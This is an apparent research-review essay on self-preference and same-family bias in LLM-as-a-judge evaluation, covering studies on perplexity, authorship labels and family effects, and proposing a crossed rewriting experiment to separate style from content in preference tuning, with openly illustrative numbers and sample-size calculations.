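Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity causes it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and had eight of the models judge pairs that included their own answers. The visitors' votes were the control for quality:

$$\text{Bias}=P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{person picks own})-P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{person picks other})$$

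GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges.

Mistaken votes can distort this measure, just as annotation errors could make a good judge look bad on EmoPrefer. If GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, half of the votes against GPT-4 are mistakes. Even a perfect judge would then have a measured "bias" of 0.49.

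To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked a given answer in each group. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At similar perplexity differences, those four favoured the more predictable answer about equally whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models prefer their own text because it usually has low perplexity.

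That evidence excludes GPT-4 because its perplexities were unavailable. Oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models, also fits the explanation badly. It assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to others' and favoured low-perplexity text, yet its self-preference was negative. Noisy votes could explain this, since they lower the measure for a model that usually loses.

It is also unclear whether the judges were responding to style. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4's opening reflects a choice about what to tell the user as well as how to word it.

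### Better answers, or just its own?

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. On tasks with known solutions, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at.

But a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with a similarly bad answer from a third model. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own bad answer as self-preference. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own only 18.7%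 of the time, 12.6 points less than for other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, this correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

Current models still show the bias under a different control. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last overall.

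Comparing ranks for the same answer gives a model no credit for writing well, but the judges can still disagree about what is true. A model that recommends a drug because it has learned that the drug is the right treatment will probably approve of that recommendation as a judge. Some self-preference could therefore be agreement about content. Ratings from physicians would help to detect shared mistakes, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting them.

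### Comparing equally predictable answers

If perplexity is the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear among answers that a judge finds equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with judges that mark individual requirements as met or not met. On two benchmarks, a program supplied the truth. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that a piece of code must pass. The researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed:

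$$\text{Ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge marks as met}}{\text{average share for models from other families}}$$

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 marked 38.0% of its own failures as met, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. That is a ratio of about 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Part of this gap could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But when GPT-5 judged tests that both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, it was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's.

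Pombal and colleagues could measure perplexity for nine judges with open weights. For each judge, they sorted all the answers it saw by perplexity and recalculated the ratio for the most predictable quarter. They included HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for which they treated a majority vote of five models as the ground truth. The second column below is a simple average of the nine judges' ratios, so it is only a rough baseline.

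| Benchmark | All answers | Most predictable quarter | 95% interval for that quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

Pombal and colleagues take the results on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench as evidence against the perplexity explanation. The LiveCodeBench result supports their reading, although a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in a group as wide as a quarter of all answers. The HealthBench result is much weaker evidence, because these nine judges showed no self-preference there on average. The perplexity explanation predicts the IFEval result.

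The nine judges also guessed which answers were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own answers and 0.72 when they didn't. This suggests that recognition matters, but judges might recognise their answers because the text is predictable to them.

### Same text, different stated author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models select story elements instead of writing stories, so no model could be recognised by its prose. Ten models each chose 20 elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

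Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. They left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every quality, these judges gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. With these two judges included, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher, but the effect was not significant in an analysis that allowed the bias to differ between judges.

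The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made it. For research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

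When a judge scores the same text differently depending on its stated author, familiar wording can't explain the difference, so stated authorship is a separate source of bias. A developer can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote each text. Real model names may affect the judge differently from the phrase "your own". When Ansari and colleagues named the author of every medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

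Chae and colleagues also count the result without labels as evidence against familiarity. A classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so each model's selections should have been familiar to it. But the researchers didn't measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of stock sentences may be about equally predictable whichever model chose them. The result also fits the view that familiarity causes self-preference, since self-preference disappeared once the models could no longer choose their own words.

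### Answers in a less familiar language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity also explains a different bias, the preference for answers in English. They used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages, so the content matched across languages and the correct option was known. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect option, one in English and the other in another language, and the English option was correct in half the set-ups. Most judges favoured English, despite instructions to ignore the language.

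For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preferences for English or Chinese options and the difference in their perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answer's language to a regression improved its predictions greatly for Yoruba but only a little for Chinese.

These figures may understate the role of perplexity. Before measuring it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 fit each option into the judge's usual way of answering, and they warn that errors in this step could make perplexity look less important. The step also deliberately removed unfamiliar phrasing, so the test can't measure how judges respond to it. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models often split words in less common languages into more pieces.

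### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour answers from a related model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four model families to 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output.

The obvious check is whether a judge supports its own family more than the others, but this confuses bias with quality. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives to candidate $c$, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Then

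$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how good the candidate's answers are in general and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from this particular judge. Comparing candidates under one judge leaves $b_c$ in the result. By that method, Qwen's judge seemed to favour its family by 16.0 points and Yi's judge seemed unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Comparing different judges of the *same* candidate cancels $b_c$.

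| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge (%) | Average support from the other three (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 |

The average advantage was 6.7 points. As a second control for quality, two people compared answers without knowing which models had written them. On 248 pairs where they agreed, adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the effect of family (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds).

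Familiarity accounted for much more of the effect of family. The judges gave text from their own family a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adding this difference to the full regression lowered the effect of family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by 1.35 before the adjustment and by 1.12 after it.

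Awuni and colleagues don't claim that perplexity causes 61% of the bias. Related models may make the same claims and mistakes, which would make each model's text both easier for the others to predict and more convincing to them. The researchers measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so the 61% figure could change with the full text.

### How much of the perplexity explanation is left?

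There is good evidence that judges tend to give extra credit to text they find predictable. But Wataoka and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that self-preference is essentially a preference for low perplexity, goes too far. Some self-preference remained among predictable code answers, and some family preference remained after adjusting for perplexity. The label effect needs a different explanation altogether.

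We still don't know whether the judges give that credit for style, because none of these studies tested answers reworded to be more familiar to one judge than to another but with the same claims. So the perplexity results are compatible with judges rewarding familiar phrasing, familiar beliefs, or both.

The bias is large enough to matter for preference tuning. The 6.7-point advantage is close to the 6.3 points by which Llama's own answers beat outside ones in Sun and colleagues' first round, and larger than most of the differences in the *InCo-DPO* comparison. These figures measure different things, and the AlpacaEval judge wasn't related to the trained models. Still, a study with a related judge could produce an effect of that size even if the models had learned the same things.

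### Choosing judges for a preference-tuning study

A preference-tuning study should use judges from several model families, none of them related to the trained model or to any model that wrote the outside answers. The judge that labels the pairs should also come from a different family than the judges that score the result. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family only for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different developers' models learn from overlapping text.

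Combining judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2. Publishing each judge's result separately is therefore worthwhile. In the rice example, the two judges' scores average 50%, which hides their disagreement about the style. Judges should also see every pair in both orders, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs.

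Where possible, the study should include tasks with checkable answers and check them with a program. Asking a language model whether code passes a test reintroduces the bias, as GPT-5's verdicts on its own failures show.

For essays and advice, the study needs many ratings from people who don't know which model wrote each answer or what data it trained on. The two raters in the family study agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, and measuring a win rate near 50% to within three points takes about 1,100 comparisons. Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see its style, so their own preferences for length and layout can affect the result.

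## What experiment would separate style from content?

An experiment that separates wording from claims needs two combinations that ordinary data lack: the model's own claims in an outside model's wording, and the outside model's claims in the model's own wording. The design proposed here combines existing methods, and its illustrative results are invented.

### Why existing data aren't enough

An approach that takes less work would leave the answers unchanged and rely on statistics. A researcher could use regression to estimate the effect of style with content held constant, or compare own and outside answers that make similar claims. Both methods require overlap, meaning the data must include answers in each style for any given content.

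Text rarely meets that requirement. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether politeness affects how quickly an email gets a reply. The topic and the writer's skill could also affect reply time, so a researcher would want to adjust for the whole text. But the text determines whether the email is polite, so politeness can't vary once the text is fixed. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, describe a similar problem with university course descriptions. Almost no description appears twice, so there is no comparable group for estimating any one description's effect on enrolment.

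The problem is severe when the source of an answer is easy to identify. Suppose a classifier separates a model's own answers from outside answers with 99.5% accuracy, which Yang and colleagues reached when identifying sources in EmoPrefer. Out of 10,000 answers, only about 50 would look as if the other source wrote them, and any matching would have to rely on those 50. They are probably unusual, such as one-line answers that any model might give.

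Regression still produces an estimate in this situation, but a very uncertain one. If the style and content scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.63 raises it by a factor of 1.7, and a correlation of 0.99 by a factor of 50.

The lower figure is realistic even for two aspects of content. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback. They trained reward models on subsets with different correlations and tested them on answers where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% with no correlation in training and 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On new answers like the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop.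 They recommend controlling the features of answers when collecting preferences.

Gui and Veitch partially work around this by learning a summary of the text that keeps what predicts the outcome and drops what reveals only the politeness. This works if polite and rude emails both occur at every level of the summary. It would fail for two models whose claims differ as consistently as their wording. In preference training, a regression on individual answers would also have no outcome to explain, because a win rate describes a whole training run, whereas each email has its own reply time.

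### Four versions of every pair

The experiment starts with, say, 10,000 prompts. The model to be trained writes a pair of answers to each prompt, and one outside model writes another pair. Because the same model writes both answers in a pair, authorship can't be used to predict which answer is labeled as preferred.

A third model, unrelated to the other two, rewrites every answer in a neutral style. If a program can check the answers, it labels the pairs. Otherwise a judge labels the neutral versions, so that the original styles have less influence on its choice. The label then stays with the claims, however they are worded. Finally, the third model rewrites each neutral answer twice, once in the trained model's style and once in the outside model's, guided by samples of each model's writing on other prompts.

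For the rice question, the trained model might work out the amount per person, while the outside model scales up the whole recipe. The chosen answers would look like this:

| | Own wording | Outside wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own content | Let's work this out!<br>• Per person: 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g<br>• For ten people: 75 × 10 = 750 g | Each person needs 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g, so ten people need 75 × 10 = 750 g. |
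| Outside content | Let's work this out!<br>• Scale factor: 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5<br>• Rice: 300 × 2.5 = 750 g | Ten people are 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times as many, so they need 300 × 2.5 = 750 g. |

The rejected answers go through the same process, and the rewriter must preserve their mistakes. Four copies of the model then train on one set each, with the same prompts, number of pairs, learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps.

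This design counts reasoning steps as content, so the rewriter may change the phrasing and layout but not the steps or their order. If a model benefits from its own answers because they break problems down in its usual way, that benefit will show up as an effect of the content source. Length counts as style, so a researcher who wants to exclude its effect needs to give the rewriter the same length target for both wordings.

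The trained model could do the rewriting itself, which would make the wording more familiar, but small models often introduce errors when they rewrite, as Mistral did with mathematics. The rewriting instructions also need to be narrow. *StageWell* warns that a rewriter with few constraints can change tone, detail and length at once.

### Reading the four results

Suppose the untrained model wins 45% of its comparisons, and training raises that by the following number of points:

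| | Own wording | Outside wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own content | 9 | 4 |
| Outside content | 7 | 3 |

The wording effect is the average benefit of own wording across the two rows, and the content-source effect is the average benefit of own content across the two columns:

$$\text{wording}=\frac{(9-4)+(7-3)}{2}=4.5,\qquad \text{content source}=\frac{(9-7)+(4-3)}{2}=1.5$$

The model's own wording adds $9-4=5$ points when the content is also its own and $7-3=4$ points when it isn't. The interaction is the difference between these two benefits, $5-4=1$ point.

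An ordinary comparison of own and outside answers would include only the 9 and the 3. The crossed design splits that six-point gap into 4.5 points for wording and 1.5 for content source. If the 7 and the 4 were swapped, the ordinary comparison would still show a six-point gap, but content source would account for 4.5 points and wording for 1.5.

The effect of content source doesn't isolate the effect of content quality, because the outside model's claims may be more accurate but harder for the trained model to learn, and those differences could cancel out. To isolate the effect of quality, the researcher would also have to vary how good the answers are within each source.

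### Rewriting the answers that don't need it

The experiment rewrites even the model's own answers in the model's own wording. Rewriting can make text clumsier or drop a detail, and the experiment has to separate that damage from the effect of style.

Suppose rewriting reduces the gain by one point, so that the model's untouched answers would produce a gain of 10 instead of 9. A researcher who compared those answers with the same content rewritten in outside wording would find a six-point difference and attribute all of it to wording, although rewriting caused one point of it.

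If the researcher ran all four sets without rewriting the two original combinations, the gains would be 10, 7, 4 and 4. The wording effect would still be 4.5 and the content-source effect 1.5, because the damage from rewriting cancels in the averages, but the interaction would rise from 1 to 3. The averages would also be wrong if rewriting did more harm in one direction than in the other.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this problem when measuring how a reward model responds to some attribute of a text. They have a language model rewrite each text to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. Let $R$ be the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ a rewrite of text $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For texts that start with the attribute ($w=1$), the estimated effect is the average of

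$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The original text's score doesn't appear, so both sides of the comparison have been through the rewriter.

The researchers tested RATE, which compares two rewrites, on film reviews. They measured the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score, and added typos only to reviews that started with one. GPT-4o changed the openings as instructed but also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the first rewrite removed the opening vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when the second restored it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's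 estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions and have an additive effect on the reward that doesn't depend on the attribute. Corrected typos fit these assumptions well, but lost facts may not, because the second rewrite can't restore what the first one dropped and may drop something else.

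The proposed design rewrites every answer into the neutral style first and then into its target style, so that all four training sets are rewritten exactly twice. Without the neutral step, the control could be weak, because a rewriter that receives text already in the target style may simply copy it.

RATE measures reward models and doesn't train a language model, so it can't replace the training runs, but it can measure the judges' style bias. Rewriting essays from prose to lists and back would give an estimate of how many points a judge adds for lists alone. In tests on several reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, so some apparent length bias may come from other differences between those answers.

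The experiment should also train on the untouched own pairs and the untouched outside pairs, as two separate sets. If the untouched own pairs work much better than the untouched outside pairs, but the rewritten versions of both work equally well, the rewriting has removed the advantage the experiment was meant to explain.

### Adding contrast within pairs

In the four main sets, both answers in a pair have the same wording. Three more sets, all with the model's own content, show what happens when the wording differs. The first two rows below repeat two of the main sets for comparison.

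| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What wording reveals about the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own wording | Own wording | Nothing |
| Outside wording | Outside wording | Nothing |
| Own wording | Outside wording | Own wording always wins |
| Outside wording | Own wording | Outside wording always wins |
| Own or outside, by coin toss | The other wording | Nothing |

The coin-toss set tests whether a style difference is harmful in itself or only when it predicts the label. If this set works as well as the average of the first two, the style difference alone does little harm.

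Tossing a coin is better than balancing the wins afterwards. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that DPO can learn an irrelevant feature in two ways. The feature may be more common in chosen answers, or it may be correlated with content across pairs. Balancing removes only the average difference. Suppose one author always uses lists and the other never does, and the list-writer's answer is the better one in 75% of pairs. A developer then discards pairs until each author wins half, leaving the following data:

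| Better answer | Share of pairs | How often the list wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List | 75% | 63% |
| Plain prose | 25% | 10% |

Lists now win half of the time overall, but the better answer wins only 63% of the time when it is a list and 90% when it is plain. With $\beta=0.1$, the two-feature model used earlier fits these data best with a content weight of 13.7 and a list weight of −8.3, so it has learned to avoid lists despite their even win rate. Assigning the wording at random, independently of the content and the label, removes both routes.

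Moya and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses the same kind of text as this experiment. They trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with the right choice. The model was right 92% of the time on similar data but only 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. They then added ties, which are pairs of about equal value with very different irrelevant details and randomly assigned labels. Accuracy stayed at 92% on similar data and rose to 87% under the reversed correlation. Because the hotels were synthetic, the researchers could make the ties exact, which is harder with essays.

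Ties can also serve as a test. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, hold back some pairs with equal content and average the squared DPO margin on them:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n^2$$

If training hasn't changed the model's relative preference between the two wordings, every $m_n$ is zero. In the rice example, one margin would compare the listed and plain versions of the same correct answer. Averaging the margins without squaring them would also show which wording training has favoured. This measure needs only the model's probabilities, so no judge can distort it.

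### Shuffling the labels

Training on preference pairs can change a model in ways that have little to do with which answer is better. Lee and colleagues, for example, found a small gain from training on maths pairs in which the wrong answer was labelled as preferred. Two more training sets would therefore use the model's own content, one set in each wording, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random.

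Suppose the shuffled sets produce gains of 2 points in the model's own wording and 0.5 in outside wording, a difference of 1.5 points. With the real labels, the gains were 9 and 4, a difference of 5 points. Exposure to the text would then account for 1.5 points of the benefit of familiar wording, and the other 3.5 would depend on the labels.

In theory, random labels shouldn't change the model on average. If a pair appears equally often in both orders, the two updates cancel at the start of training and later pull the margin back towards zero. But in a real dataset, each pair has only one label, which the model can memorise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tied pairs can harm translation and summarisation unless the loss allows for ties. Training on the shuffled sets could therefore make the model worse, so the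 researcher should report their results alongside the subtraction.

### Checking the wording and the claims

An attribution classifier can check whether the rewriter changed the wording. It should train on answers that express each set of claims in both wordings, then identify the wording of answers to new prompts. If the claims differed between the two wordings in training, the classifier could learn to distinguish the answers by their claims, as the Bible classifier trained by Liu and colleagues did.

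The researcher should test whether a separate classifier can distinguish the rewritten answers from the trained model's real ones. It probably can fairly often, since classifiers could still identify most authors after a paraphrase. The researcher should also compare the perplexity of the two wordings under the trained model. If the rewritten answers only partly match the model's normal style, the experiment tests a weak version of familiarity and may underestimate its effect.

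Content needs a stricter check than asking whether two texts mean the same thing. For each answer, a checker should list the claims and reasoning steps in the original, then mark each one as kept, changed or missing in every rewritten version and note any additions. A program should confirm that correct answers are still correct and that wrong answers still contain the same error. If one version fails, the experimenter has to remove the prompt from all four main sets so that they still cover the same questions.

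The factual part of the experiment can start from the method in *Style-Debiased DPO*, in which a judge scores how far two answers agree on the facts, from 0 to 1. For a question about a date or a name, the judge needs only the two answers. For a question about causes or motives, it also gets the source document, because two answers can give different reasons and both be right. The method uses a cutoff of 0.5, which is too lenient for this experiment because every claim must be preserved.

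People should also check a random sample. If they find no changed claims in 300 rewrites, the true rate of changes is probably below 1%. Errors in chosen answers deserve the most attention, because Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers matters more than that of rejected ones.

### A similar design for school essays

Education researchers have used rewriting to separate content from style, though to explain grades rather than to train a model. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) studied 20,759 essays by American school students. Students from richer backgrounds scored 0.67 points higher on average on a 1-to-6 scale. GPT-4o rewrote each essay at six levels of writing quality, with instructions to keep the arguments. It also produced neutral rewrites as a control.

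After averaging over the rewrites, the researchers used the remaining gap between the two groups to measure content and the part that disappeared to measure style. Content accounted for 69% of the original gap and style for 26%. The other 5% came from differences in how the two groups' essays were scored.

This calculation assumes that the effects of content and style add without interacting and that a given rewrite shifts both groups' scores equally. The crossed training design would measure the interaction. Kunievsky and Pertusi also had no human grades for the rewritten essays, so they estimated them with a statistical model trained on the grades of the originals. A grader's response to an essay also doesn't show what a language model would learn from it.

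Their content check rejected between 0.19% and 3.96% of the rewrites, depending on the target level. These rates are encouraging, but GPT-4o both wrote and checked the rewrites, and it gave each essay a single verdict. In one of their examples, a student mentions projects that give students "the ability to learn over the summer". In the most polished version, this becomes "a structured opportunity for summer learning". The word "structured" adds slightly to the argument, and a claim-by-claim check would be more likely to catch it.

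### Familiar wording or better wording?

Even if the experiment isolates an effect of wording, familiarity may not be the cause. The trained model's style may be clearer, in which case any model would learn more from it.

The researcher can test this by training the outside model on the same four sets, since the text in the outside model's wording is now the familiar text. Suppose the first model gains 4.5 points more from its own wording than from the outside model's, and the outside model gains 2.5 points more from its own wording than from the first model's. If familiarity is worth $F$ points to each model and the first model's wording is better for both models by $Q$ points, then $F+Q=4.5$ and $F-Q=2.5$, so $F=3.5$ and $Q=1$. If the outside model had also learned more from the first model's wording, most of the 4.5-point difference would have come from the clarity of that wording.

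The final judge's style preferences could still distort the result, even if the judge is unrelated to either model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting a model's answers in another style reduced, but didn't eliminate, the model's preference for them when it acted as judge. The researcher could therefore have judges grade each test answer twice, once as written and once after a rewrite in a neutral style. A gain that disappears in the neutral version probably came from presentation, provided the rewriter didn't also correct the answer.

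### How many prompts and training runs?

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, one model's result has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}\approx1.8\text{ points}$$

The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four such results. If each model answered a different set of 805 prompts, the interaction's standard error would be twice that of a single result, or about 3.5 points. The wording and content-source effects are each half of a similar sum, so their standard errors would be about 1.8 points.

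Testing all four models on the same prompts makes the comparisons more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and that shared difficulty cancels when the models are compared. If any two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard errors fall by about 30%. The last column below gives the number of shared prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% significance level.

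| Effect | Size in the example | Standard error, separate prompts | Standard error, shared prompts | Shared prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 480 |
| Content source | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4,400 |
| Interaction | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 39,000 |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough to measure the wording effect in this example but far too few to measure the other two. A researcher who found a one-point interaction on AlpacaEval would still know almost nothing about the true interaction.

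These figures don't include random variation between training runs. Training on the same data in a different random order produces a slightly different model, and adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation. If results vary by one point between runs, using a single run per training set raises the standard error of the interaction from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Averaging five runs per set lowers it to 2.6. Using the same five random orders for every set may help further, because some of the variation between runs could also cancel.

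Averages can also hide opposite effects, like the split between coding and personal recommendations that Li and Khashabi found. With 200 shared prompts per task, the wording effect within one task has a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect of seven points, the size of their gap for coding, but not an effect of three. The researcher should therefore choose a few kinds of task in advance and collect several hundred prompts for each.

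Rewriting the answers costs much less than training the models. The design needs three rewrites of each of 40,000 answers, or 120,000 in total. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, which suggests a cost of around $150, or more for long answers. There are 11 training sets (four main, two untouched, three contrast and two shuffled), and each needs five training runs, for a total of 55. Training the outside model on the four main sets adds another 20. A team that can't afford all of these runs could start with the four main sets and the two untouched ones, and add the others only if a wording effect appears.
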